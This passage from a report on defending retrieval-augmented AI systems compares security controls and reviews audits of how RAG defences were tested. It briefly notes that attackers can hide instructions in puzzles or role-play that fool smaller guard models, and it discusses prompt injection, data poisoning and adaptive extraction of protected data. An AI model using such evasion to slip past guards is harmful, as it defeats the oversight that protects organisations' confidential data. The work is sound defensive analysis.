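| Output filter | Text that matches a protected source | The right sources and decoding | About 3–20 ms in one test | Some: one filter changed 7–17% of ordinary answers | Lists and detection rules |
| Egress control | Requests to forbidden destinations | Permitted sites that don't pass data on | Usually small | Those that need new sites, images or previews | Allow-lists |
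| Human approval | Actions a person recognises as wrong | An accurate prompt and an attentive person | Until someone replies | Unattended tasks | Staff time |
| Separate guard model | Injections the guard recognises | A guard the same text doesn't fool | Up to another full model call | Harmless text it blocks | Testing against new attacks |
| The answering model's own resistance | Nothing | A model that isn't compromised | Usually none | Harmless requests it refuses | Testing each new model |

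These figures come from different systems, so a developer can't add them together. The upkeep column is estimated from how each control works, because the studies rarely measured staff time. Even so, some differences are large enough to guide a choice. A permission check adds a few hundredths of a second and loses few answers, while strict labels can block a large share of ordinary tasks.

Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* explains that an attacker can hide an instruction in a puzzle or role-play that the main model can decode but a small guard model can't. A guard as powerful as the main model would miss fewer of these attacks, but it would slow down every request and use more tokens. Red Hat compares guards to web application firewalls, which can catch known attacks but don't fix an insecure application.

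### How well researchers have tested the defences

Liu and colleagues examined 118 papers that tested defences for RAG systems, and 108 (92%) reported an improvement. Nine reported mixed effects, and one reported that its defence made things worse. Successful defences are probably easier to publish, and their designers choose the tests, so the 92% is a poor guide to how likely a company is to get the same benefit.

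The attackers in these studies were usually weak. They could make only one query in 51 of the studies and none in another 25. Only 11 studies let an attacker make several queries and adapt to the responses. This matters because Liu and colleagues' own adaptive attacker recovered far more facts after three questions than after one.

Adaptive attackers recovered protected information in three of eight studies of defences meant to keep protected wording out of answers, and in two of six studies of defences meant to keep out personal identifiers. They did so in only one of 26 studies of access control. The numbers are small, and not all the studies tested adaptive attacks, so this comparison can't establish how much safer access control is. The results fit the earlier evidence that rewording a request doesn't get past a permission check.

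Liu and colleagues raised high concern about uncertainty analysis in 72 papers (61%), because these gave single figures without confidence intervals, variation between runs or statistical tests. If a defence reduces leaks from 10 in 50 attempts to 5 in 50, the difference could easily be due to chance. A company comparing two products on such figures might choose the worse one.

Only 21 of the 118 papers mainly measured whether protected content appeared in an answer or could be reconstructed. The largest group, with 47 papers, dealt with problems such as planted documents, prompt injection and wrong attribution. A system could pass many of those tests and still quote a confidential document to anyone who asked. Only 16 studies considered a user with legitimate access, although such a user is the most likely to find a password on a wiki page.

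The test documents were often unsuitable as well. The three most common collections contain general questions and answers, including Natural Questions, which 35 papers used. Only 12 papers used the Enron emails, which are closer to what a company would index. Low leakage from public encyclopedia articles is weak evidence that a system would protect salary files.

Independent testing is rarer still. Liu and colleagues had some concern about the independence of the evaluation in 109 papers and low concern in only one, because researchers almost always tested their own defences against attacks they had implemented themselves. The papers Liu and colleagues discuss include Arceo and Narsing's test of permission checks, Budigi and Sirigiri's database comparison, and Lorenzo and colleagues' learned filter. Researchers also study attacks more often than defences. Mu and colleagues reviewed 152 papers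 on RAG security and found that data poisoning alone accounted for 28.4% of the literature, about twice the share for general defence frameworks.

Liu and colleagues estimate that their audit's search missed about 27 eligible studies, with a plausible range of 6 to 318. Most of the 118 papers in the audit were preprints, and some may have improved since. The audit covers only RAG defences, so it provides little evidence about research on sandboxes or egress controls.

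These weaknesses affect some controls more than others. A company can verify a permission filter without knowing every attack, by checking that the filter applies to every search and that the labels are right. It can't verify a learned redactor or an injection detector this way, because the result depends on wording that an attacker can change. For those controls, a study without an adaptive attacker omits the most important test.
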